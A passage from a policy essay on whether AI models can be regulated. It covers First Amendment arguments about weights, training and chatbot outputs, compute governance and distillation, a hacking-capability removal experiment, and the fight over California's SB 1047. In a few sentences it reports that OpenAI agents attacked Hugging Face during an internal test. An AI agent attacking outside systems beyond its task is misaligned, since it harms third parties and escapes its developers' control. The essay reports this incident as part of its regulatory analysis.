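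This is a good reply, but he slightly oversimplifies the case law. He writes that courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression, even though it is nearly as unreadable as weights. According to the Third Circuit, the *Corley* judges presumed that object code was protected when one programmer sent it to another. A researcher who shares weights with a colleague could argue that they are protected for the same reason.

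Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. The government couldn't ban a video game by saying that its object code isn't speech, because players have a right to the game. Similarly, a ban on distributing weights might violate the rights of people who need them to use a model. He thinks this exception is limited, because most people use models that run on a company's servers. He also accepts that the First Amendment would apply if someone released weights to protest AI regulation, but the government could still win under the test it passed in O'Brien's case.

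So whether weights count as speech may matter less than it seems. Even if a court decided that they did, a law against releasing dangerous ones would still resemble the law in *Corley*, because it would restrict a file for what it lets people do. The government would have to show a real danger and avoid restricting much more speech than necessary. A ban on all open-weight models could easily fail that standard, since most of them help nobody build a weapon. The government would have a better chance of defending a ban limited to models that had shown dangerous abilities in testing.

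### Training a model

Courts have said much less about training. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) makes the fullest case for protecting training as speech. He argues that an AI company makes editorial choices when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and designs its guardrails. The Supreme Court has protected similar choices by newspaper editors and parade organisers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the justices also said that social media companies engage in expression when they decide which posts to show in a feed.

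The comparison with editing works well against a law that tells developers which opinions to include in the training data. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, similarly warn that the First Amendment is an obstacle to regulating the contents of the documents that set a model's values. The comparison works less well against a limit on training compute, which would apply equally to a model trained on Karl Marx and one trained on Friedrich Hayek.

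Even a rule that ignores content can burden speech by restricting what people need to produce it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The tax exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few large papers paid it, and the Court objected to that too. Compute thresholds also affect a small number of large companies. A state could answer that it sets them because very capable models may be dangerous, while Minnesota had no similar concern about ink. But the state would need evidence of that danger, and a threshold that predicted danger poorly would be harder to defend.

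### Chatbot outputs and the Garcia case

The dispute over outputs is the most active. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had been talking to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that users have a First Amendment right to receive chatbot output.

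In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway declined to treat a chatbot's outputs as speech at that stage of the case. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind such chatbots). She did not rule out treating the outputs as speech later, and she let the company raise its users' First Amendment rights. The parties later settled. Because this was an early ruling by one trial judge, which other courts don't have to follow, *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) is right to call the question unsettled.

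Barthold thinks Conway was wrong, mainly because readers have rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans notify the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The justices relied on the rights of the American who wanted to read it, not those of a foreign publisher. Barthold concludes that people have a right to read what a machine writes even if the machine has no rights.

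Conway doubted that there was enough human choice behind a chatbot's words. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked in her *Moody* opinion whether a company is still making an expressive choice when it lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful. Barthold replies that the First Amendment undoubtedly protects Jackson Pollock's paintings, even though Pollock didn't know exactly where his paint would land. In a shorter essay from April 2026, *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold also rejects the argument that governments can regulate chatbots as products, pointing out that books and films are products too. Paradis (2024) likewise relies on *Moody* in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*.

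The law professor Peter Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He argues that safety laws will have to limit what models produce, because near-future systems could carry out cyberattacks or help make new viruses. If those outputs were protected speech, safety laws would face the most demanding constitutional tests. That risk makes the dispute important, but it doesn't by itself show that the outputs aren't speech.

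The consequence may also be less severe than Salib fears, because the government sometimes wins under strict scrutiny. In 2010 the Supreme Court applied a demanding test to a federal ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, and upheld it even though it covered teaching. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers. A narrow law against giving people working instructions for a nerve agent could probably survive, but a law against "harmful" answers probably could not.

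Barthold says governments can regulate AI companies' cybersecurity, data practices and energy use. He also allows that some families might get around the First Amendment by showing that a chatbot actively facilitated a suicide, though he thinks the standard of proof should be high.

His argument about readers is much weaker for AI agents. When an agent moves money or logs into a server, its output goes to another computer. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote a lot of text, but their commands were, in *Corley*'s terms, instructions to a machine, and gave citizens no books or opinions to read. A court could protect a chatbot's political essay and still let a government regulate what agents do.

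### Dean Ball and the order against Anthropic

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on entity-based regulation, wants courts to protect frontier AI but thinks "code is speech" is too weak an argument for it. He said this after two weeks of unusual government action, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

The export control on Fable 5 was a Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic withdrew both models for everybody because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the order unprecedented. The administration also asked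 OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The administration's new scheme for reviewing models was formally voluntary, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes it as backed by the threat of export controls.

Ball called for lawyers to move beyond "'code is speech' copium" (slang for a comforting delusion) and find cases showing that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. He also wanted them to work out who outside the AI companies could sue. He put more weight on the technology being a large *language* model. He admitted that the national security issues would make such cases difficult.

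Ball doesn't expect this to make safety regulation impossible, and he says that is partly why he would regulate companies rather than models. He accepts that the First Amendment could block some rules that might be useful, such as detailed requirements for how developers align their models. He sees this as a drawback of having a constitution that leaves ultimate authority with the people.

The EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein in the 1990s, still uses the older argument. In its response to the order, it said restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns as restricting encryption. But it conceded that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI might eventually justify limited regulation.

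Mowshowitz warns people who want broad protection that it could backfire. He expects that if courts stopped the government from controlling how people use a model, it would instead try to prevent developers from training very capable models or limit who could run them. This political prediction is plausible, since officials would still have the same fears and fewer ways to act on them.

On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the June order. A judge could also have rejected the order without ruling on speech. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether sending a prompt and getting an answer counts as an export. The export rules treat giving source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but they exclude object code, and someone who uses Fable sees neither the model's code nor its weights.

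Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a free speech case about what the company's people said in public, not about its AI models. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to authorise all lawful military uses of its Claude models. In August 2026 a district court in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech. In September a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the same constitutional claims about a parallel designation, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Since both cases concerned public statements, neither ruling establishes that an AI model is speech.

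### Compelled disclosure and the xAI case

Many AI safety laws require companies to disclose information rather than forbid them to say something. The First Amendment limits these requirements too. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for gay couples, because that would have forced her to express a message she disagreed with. Özden (2026) applies that case to AI developers in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*. The case would be a strong precedent against a law that made developers train a model to endorse the government's opinions.

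Businesses often have to disclose facts, however, such as the ingredients in food or the interest rate on a loan. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision about lawyers' advertisements, a government can usually require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. The requirement has to be reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not too burdensome, which is a much easier test to meet than strict scrutiny. Unlike a ban, a disclosure rule also removes nothing from public discussion, and the company can still say whatever else it likes.

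Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover matters such as where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. xAI argues that the law, in force since January 2026, compels it to speak and takes its trade secrets without compensation. A district judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and by November the Ninth Circuit had heard the company's appeal.

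The case matters for safety laws that depend on disclosure, but a win for xAI would do little to support the argument that code cannot be regulated, because the speech at issue is a plain-English statement that xAI's staff would have to write. A chemical company could make the same objection to a law requiring it to disclose its ingredients, and that would not make chemicals speech.

The Ninth Circuit has been sceptical of disclosure laws that require companies to give opinions. In 2024 it blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation, and a requirement in another California law that companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. SB 53 is probably safer because it deals with catastrophic risks, not lawful but offensive opinions. But a company could still object that its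 estimate of such a risk is a judgement rather than an uncontroversial fact.

### The safety rules most at risk in court

The table gives a rough estimate of how vulnerable different rules are to a First Amendment challenge. Courts have decided very few cases about AI, and a Supreme Court ruling on gun files could change some of these estimates.

| Rule | What judges would probably ask | Risk to the rule |
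|---|---|---|
| Protect weights from theft, or keep test models off the internet | Does the rule restrict speech at all? | Low |
| Report safety incidents or training compute | Is the information factual, and is the burden reasonable? | Low |
| Publish an assessment of catastrophic risks | Is the company stating facts or opinions? | Moderate |
| Don't release the weights of models with dangerous abilities | Is the rule about what the model can do, and is it narrow enough? | Moderate |
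| Get a licence before releasing a model | How much freedom do officials have to refuse? | Moderate to high |
| Make a model express or avoid certain opinions | Is there a compelling reason, and no gentler way? | High |

Licensing is risky because judges particularly dislike laws that require official permission to speak. In the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, the court objected that officials could refuse an export licence almost as they pleased and that applicants had no prompt way to challenge a refusal in court. Congress could reduce this risk by listing the dangerous AI abilities that justify a refusal, giving officials a deadline to decide and letting developers appeal quickly to a judge.

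The same doctrine would help address Cochrane's fear that officials would use an approval process for censorship. If a model's outputs are protected speech, courts would be most likely to strike down conditions such as a demand for certain political answers. A test of whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent would be much more likely to survive.

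## Whether copying and borders defeat regulation

The practical version of the code argument is that people will get around a rule on AI, even if it is worthwhile, clearly written and constitutional, because AI models are files. Copying a file costs almost nothing, copies cross borders easily, and nobody can recall them. This is the strongest part of the code argument, since all three claims are true. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett (not the Barnett who argues for accelerating AI) writes that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. That fits on a wallet-sized drive, and a fast home internet connection could send it abroad in a little over two hours.

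### Barlow's declaration and the spread of PGP

In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead who had co-founded the EFF, published "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" to protest against a new US law that restricted indecent material online. He told governments that they had no right to rule the internet and no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". Their laws dealt with physical things, he wrote, and "there is no matter here".

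The encryption program PGP seemed to support him. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released it free in 1991, and it soon reached other countries, although exporting strong encryption required a licence. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and ended the investigation in January 1996 without charging him. Supporters later exported the program's source code as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned. By 2000 the government had relaxed most of the rules that Bernstein and Junger were fighting in court.

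The export rules had more effect on companies. Netscape gave most foreign customers a version of its browser with much weaker encryption, and in 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by it in eight days. So the rules changed what most people abroad used, but arguably for the worse, because ordinary shoppers got poor security while anyone determined to hide something could use PGP.

### Howard on changing a released model

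In *Politicians can't change math*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) applies the argument to open-weight models. He says nobody can guarantee that a released model is harmless, because other people can change it. He criticizes California's SB 1047, which by his account required developers to swear, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability even if someone altered up to a quarter of its weights. Howard says that changing fewer than 0.1% of the weights can completely change how a model behaves. He compares the bill to holding a microwave manufacturer responsible for ovens that customers have rebuilt. In his analogy, manufacturers would stop selling ovens, and people would have to take their food to a microwaving service.

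Howard is right that no developer could honestly give such a guarantee. But a law can require less. Two months after his essay, California's legislators removed the perjury penalty and changed the bill to require "reasonable care". Some changes to a model are much harder than others. Before releasing a model, a developer could pay experts to try to make it dangerous and measure how much time, data and computing they need. The results would help distinguish a model that a teenager could turn into a weapon from one that would take a skilled team a year, though they wouldn't be a guarantee.

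The microwave comparison also leaves out the scale of the harm. A modified model might help someone start an epidemic, which would endanger far more people than a rebuilt oven in one kitchen.

Howard himself thinks AI can be regulated. He would outlaw harmful uses such as election interference, regulate services like ChatGPT, or make developers responsible for models that nobody has altered. He objects to one kind of duty, and only for models whose weights the developer gives away.

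### How states reach people online

The law professor Lawrence Lessig replied to Barlow in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He argued that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture, by which he meant how the physical or digital world is built. Smoking is one of his examples. The law forbids selling cigarettes to children, norms stop people from lighting up in a friend's car, and the price limits how many cigarettes people buy. The amount of nicotine in a cigarette, which is part of its architecture, affects how hard it is to quit.

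Governments can use law to change norms, markets and architecture. For example, a 1994 US law requires telephone companies to build networks that the police can tap. With an open-weight model, the law can punish a hacker who uses it, and norms may discourage researchers from sharing a dangerous version. The price of chips limits who can run the largest models. Architecture, meaning how the model is built, includes what the developer left out of the training data. Copying weakens architectural constraints the most, because users can retrain their copies.

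The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu explained in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that even when a state cannot punish a foreign website, it can act against companies within its territory that people need to use the site, such as internet providers, search engines and banks.

In 2000, two French groups sued Yahoo because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia for auction on its American site. Yahoo said it couldn't tell which visitors were French. Experts told the judge that Yahoo could identify about 70% of them from their internet addresses, and nearly 90% if it also asked visitors for their nationality. The judge ordered Yahoo to block French users, and could enforce the order because Yahoo had a subsidiary in France. In January 2001, Yahoo banned the items from its auctions altogether, though it denied doing so because of the ruling.

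AI has intermediaries too. Most people use models through a company's website or app, and businesses that run open-weight models often rent computers from large cloud companies. A government can require these companies to block a model or report suspicious customers. It has much less power over someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machines or rents computers in a country that doesn't cooperate.

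### What an imperfect rule can achieve

The court's experts expected at least a tenth of French users to get past Yahoo's filter, but the judge still thought the filter worth having. Similarly, smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs into the United States in the mid-1990s, after the Montreal Protocol restricted them. World production still fell steeply, and the ozone layer is recovering.

A rule that some people evade could still reduce the risk from AI. Suppose that 100 people want to use a model for a serious attack, and that each independently has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If a rule stops 90 of them, the chance falls to about 10%.

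The benefit is much smaller if the attackers are more capable. If each of the 100 attackers has a 10% chance of succeeding, at least one almost certainly will, and stopping 90 of them still leaves a 65% chance that at least one does. The ten who get around a rule are also likely to be more skilled than the 90 who give up. An imperfect rule is therefore most useful against harms like fraud, where every attack prevented is a gain, and less reassuring when a single success could kill millions of people.

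Delaying a model's spread can also help. If defenders have a model that finds software flaws for a year before criminals get it, they can use that year to fix the flaws it finds. How much a delay helps depends on the harm, because companies can repair software faster than scientists can develop and distribute a vaccine.

### How compute governance works

Barlow's claim that "there is no matter here" was close to true of PGP, which ran on a home computer. It is false for the training of a frontier model, which requires tens of thousands of specialised chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Girish Sastry and 18 co-authors argue that this gives governments something to control. People can easily share data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical, and very few companies can make the best ones. Regulation based on chips, known as compute governance,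 could work as follows:

1. Governments track the chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. With the help of such companies, officials could keep a register of who owns large numbers of them.
2. They locate the data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity.
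3. They require developers or cloud companies to report any training run above a certain size.
4. They set conditions for the run, such as protecting the weights from thieves or pausing to test for dangerous abilities.
5. They check that the developer has told the truth, using inspectors or monitoring devices, and cut off the supply of chips if it hasn't.

These rules can apply before a model exists, when there is no file to copy. The United States has already tried parts of the system. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, though President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The monitoring devices are much less advanced. Peter Barnett says they need to progress beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments.

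Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures are desirable. They warn that compute governance could threaten privacy, expose trade secrets and concentrate power, and they recommend not regulating small-scale computing.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with human extinction from AI, describes a stricter system. Governments would ban training runs above a threshold, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the threshold easier to evade. Countries would inspect each other. He says political leaders are unlikely to accept this today, but notes that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

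He focuses on training because controlling a finished model is much harder. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips are enough to run it. A developer also can't prove that it has deleted a model, because training normally leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and any of them might have leaked.

### Smuggling and distillation

Smuggling weakens compute governance at its first step. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were Nvidia H100s, a leading chip at the time, and were gathered in one place, they could have done 10^26 operations in about three weeks. But smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, which makes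 a run of that size much harder.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer use fewer chips. Epoch AI, a research group, cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities and needed only 3% of the larger model's training compute. Frontier models are far more complicated, so those numbers may not apply to them. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that distillation could allow a developer to stay below a legal threshold.

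To try to stop others from distilling its model, a company can watch for accounts that send huge numbers of questions. This is difficult because the questions can be spread across thousands of accounts and look like ordinary use.

People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it theft and threatened sanctions against overseas developers. Masnick replies that distillation is a form of learning, much like training a model on copyrighted books. He also reports doubts that the Chinese company Moonshot could have distilled its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5, which had been available only briefly. The White House separately accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

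Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger one, so it helps a developer catch up more than take the lead. Rules on chips could therefore still slow the first company to reach a dangerous capability without stopping others from following soon afterwards.

### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a model that once took C operations takes

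C ÷ r^t

If the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls to a third each year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years. A law that still applied only above 10^26 operations would not cover the new model.

Nobody knows precisely how fast the training compute needed for a given capability is falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold fall each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, then compared capability with training compute. Its central estimate was sixfold a year, but the plausible range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold. The range is wide partly because the paper estimated the effect of extra compute from only three families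 of Meta's Llama models, and the estimates differed greatly between families.

Ho's more recent best guess, in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its sixtyfold estimate on the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. The estimate depends on the author's judgement about how much weight to give each level.

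The table's last column gives the time, at each rate, until 10^24 operations would be enough to match a model that originally took 10^26. About 1,000 H100 chips could do 10^24 operations in a month, compared with 100,000 chips for 10^26.

| Fall in compute needed each year | Where the figure comes from | Operations needed after three years | Years until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 1.3 × 10^25 | 6.6 |
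| 3-fold | Illustration | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^23 | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 |

So a threshold could remain useful for several years or go out of date in little more than one. But small developers may benefit less than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains appear only in large training runs. In its experiments, switching from an older design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 6 at 10^15 operations but 26 at 3 × 10^16. Those runs were tiny by current standards, so applying the result to frontier models requires a lot of extrapolation.

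The compute needed to train a model is also different from the price of using it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a finding that prices for a given level of performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Those prices depend on competition and running costs as well as on how the model was trained. A legislator who used them to adjust a training compute threshold would probably lower it much too fast.

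Lowering the threshold every year to keep covering the same capabilities would also bring many universities and small companies under the law. At a rate of tenfold a year, the threshold would have to fall from 10^26 to 10^23 operations within three years, and about 100 H100s could do 10^23 operations in a month.

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). As long as that continues, the companies with the most chips will probably be the first to develop a new dangerous capability. A high compute threshold can cover those companies and give everyone else time to prepare before smaller developers catch up.

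### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Once a developer publishes a capable model's weights, other people don't need to train their own. The July 2026 open letter defending open-weight models concedes the main point of the copying argument. It states that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse (full text in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia and Microsoft led the group behind the letter. It had 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

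The signatories ask governments not to restrict open-weight models, because they think such models increase competition and let customers control their own data. They also say that defenders need models as good as those attackers use, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. These are claims about whether a ban would be desirable, not whether governments are able to impose one, so they belong with the intelligence argument more than the code argument.

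Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the company's response that it had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and he described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He also opposed stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, arguing that this would not prevent attacks because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. The export rules on encryption had a similar weakness.

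Amodei disagrees with the signatories about who benefits from dangerous capabilities. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but that defending against it would take years. He therefore wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

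Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But whether open models help attackers more than defenders is partly testable. The answer may differ between fields, with openness helping defenders in cybersecurity and attackers in biology.

### Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can reduce a model's dangerous abilities before giving it away, and Moonshot tried this in October 2026. Its earlier model, Kimi K3, had refused very little, and it helped with offensive hacking without objecting when the British and American governments' AI testing institutes evaluated it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. However, K3 was much worse at hacking than the best American models. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its overall estimate of K3's ability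 came from a single test with 41 tasks.

For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. It kept the material on general coding. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

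Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts for comparison. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

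The cuts roughly doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. This is probably in part because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, so a model that gets better at coding also gets better at hacking. The cuts may also have come too late to have a larger effect, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training, and K3 already had some hacking ability.

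Someone could also train the missing skills back in. Adjusting a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the compute of its initial training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Or they could download DeepSeek's model instead, which did better on the same test. Moonshot's experiment shows that a developer can measurably weaken a dangerous ability before release, but this has little effect if its competitors don't do the same.

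### Which rules still work after release

Copying defeats some rules completely and others hardly at all, as the table shows.

| Rule | Before the weights are public | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights from theft | Effective if security is good | Pointless |
| Test for dangerous abilities | The developer can change or withhold the model | Tests can only warn people |
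| Remove dangerous training data | Weakens the ability | Users can retrain the model |
| Monitor users and block abusers | Works for models on the developer's computers | Works only where a company hosts the model |
| Punish hacking, fraud and weapon-making | Works if the police can find the offender | Works if the police can find the offender |
| Control dangerous laboratory materials | Makes attacks harder | Makes attacks harder |

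Laws that apply to people and physical things remain the most effective after a model is released. For example, governments can require companies that make DNA to check customers and refuse orders for the genes of dangerous viruses. That check works whichever model helped the customer, and even if the customer used no AI. Howard's preferred rules on harmful uses also remain effective, though they mostly apply after the harm has occurred.

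Even after a model has been copied, a court can make its developer pay for a careless release, and the prospect of liability may make the developer more careful beforehand. But the payment wouldn't remove any of the copies.

Release is the most important deadline for open-weight models because testing and security have to come first. The developer of a closed model has more chances to correct a mistake, as long as nobody steals the weights.

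Borders limit even rules that apply before a model is released. An American testing law could delay an American model but not one that a company in Beijing publishes for anyone to download. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and he thinks limited cooperation may be possible because biological weapons threaten China too. The Chinese government also worries about dangerous AI leaving the country. According to AsiaOne, in October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. China could stop a Moonshot release that the United States could not, because the company is subject to Chinese law.

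## Why these arguments are used against safety policy

With a general argument, opponents of AI safety policy can answer every proposal at once instead of each one separately. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills by October 2026, according to a count in Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

A rule is worthwhile if Δp × H > C + B. If nobody can regulate code, no rule lowers the probability of harm, so Δp is zero for all 99 bills. If more intelligence always makes the world better, then B, the benefit that a rule delays or prevents, always outweighs whatever the rule achieves. Both arguments are tempting because they let people skip working out what a particular audit or reporting duty would cost or prevent, which is slow work with uncertain results.

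Supporters of AI safety policy also have to show that a rule reduces risk, because a bad rule could leave the risk unchanged or make it worse. Some skip this step because, if the harm is human extinction, even a tiny reduction in its probability seems to justify almost any rule.

### Why anyone would fear a futile rule

Marc Andreessen gave $25 million to a political committee that campaigns for light regulation, so he probably thinks rules on AI have an effect.

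The two arguments fit together only if rules burden law-abiding companies without stopping bad actors, in which case Δp is close to zero while C and B are large. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made roughly this case in a letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 1047. The firm called the bill's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil". It pointed out that federal law already forbids biological weapons and large cyberattacks, that Chinese companies were catching up, and that developers could move to another state.

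The argument that code cannot be regulated is most convincing when the harm is likely to come from a terrorist who already has a copy of an open-weight model, or from a developer in a country that ignores American law. It is much less convincing about accidents at law-abiding companies. For example, OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, is based in San Francisco, so a Californian rule on testing would have applied to the company that created the risk.

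### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 is a good case study because it nearly became law. Both houses of the California legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It also applied to anyone who adapted such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Before training a model of this kind, a developer had to:

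- protect it from thieves, including highly skilled ones;
- be able to shut down the training and every copy under its control;
- write a safety plan, publish it with limited redactions, and follow it.

The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

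From 2026, developers would have needed an independent audit every year and would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general. These included a model doing something no user had asked for that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was injured. That definition might have covered the July 2026 attack, which the later SB 53 largely does not cover, but only if OpenAI's research model was above the compute threshold.

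### Who opposed the bill, and how

Andreessen had tweeted that restricting AI meant restricting mathematics, but his firm's letter made the more ordinary argument that the law should penalise bad conduct and not target AI technology. This is close to Andrew Ng's position. Anjney Midha, one of the firm's partners, likewise objected in an interview with the firm that the bill would "regulate the model layer itself".

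The firm also argued in the letter that, as far as it knew, no software developer had ever had to certify a product's risks to a government, under penalty of perjury, before selling it. That may be true of the perjury clause, but companies that make software for aircraft and medical use have long had to satisfy a regulator before they can sell it.

Some of the letter's factual claims were weak. It said that even young start-ups routinely have training costs above $100 million, but its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors. A company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one model. The letter also objected to a "kill switch", but the California Assembly's analysts explained that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, so open models that people downloaded would not contain a switch.

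The firm had a stronger case when it complained that the version it had read covered adapted models whatever they cost. Legislators then added the $10 million minimum. They also replaced the guarantee of safety, which Jeremy Howard and the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* had criticised, with a duty of reasonable care. These narrow objections led to changes in the bill, but a claim that law can never control software could not have.

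Many other critics relied on neither general argument. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's goals but thought it needed changes to avoid harming open-source developers. House Science Committee Democrats objected that it concentrated on hypothetical disasters and neglected problems people already had, such as discrimination and deepfakes. In a later letter, they added that the tests and standards needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped", an objection about timing that better tests would answer.

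The large developers were divided. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic gave the amended version qualified support. It said the benefits probably outweighed the costs but parts of the bill were still "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, also supported the bill.

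### The reasons in the veto message

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, made three objections to the bill. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it might give people "a false sense of security" if smaller models turned out to be just as dangerous. It applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. And it was not based on enough evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

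None of these is the strong form of either argument. Newsom wrote that the state must not wait for a catastrophe, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He expressly disagreed with people who say there is no problem to solve. He would not have called for these measures if he believed that law can't control software or that more intelligence is always good.

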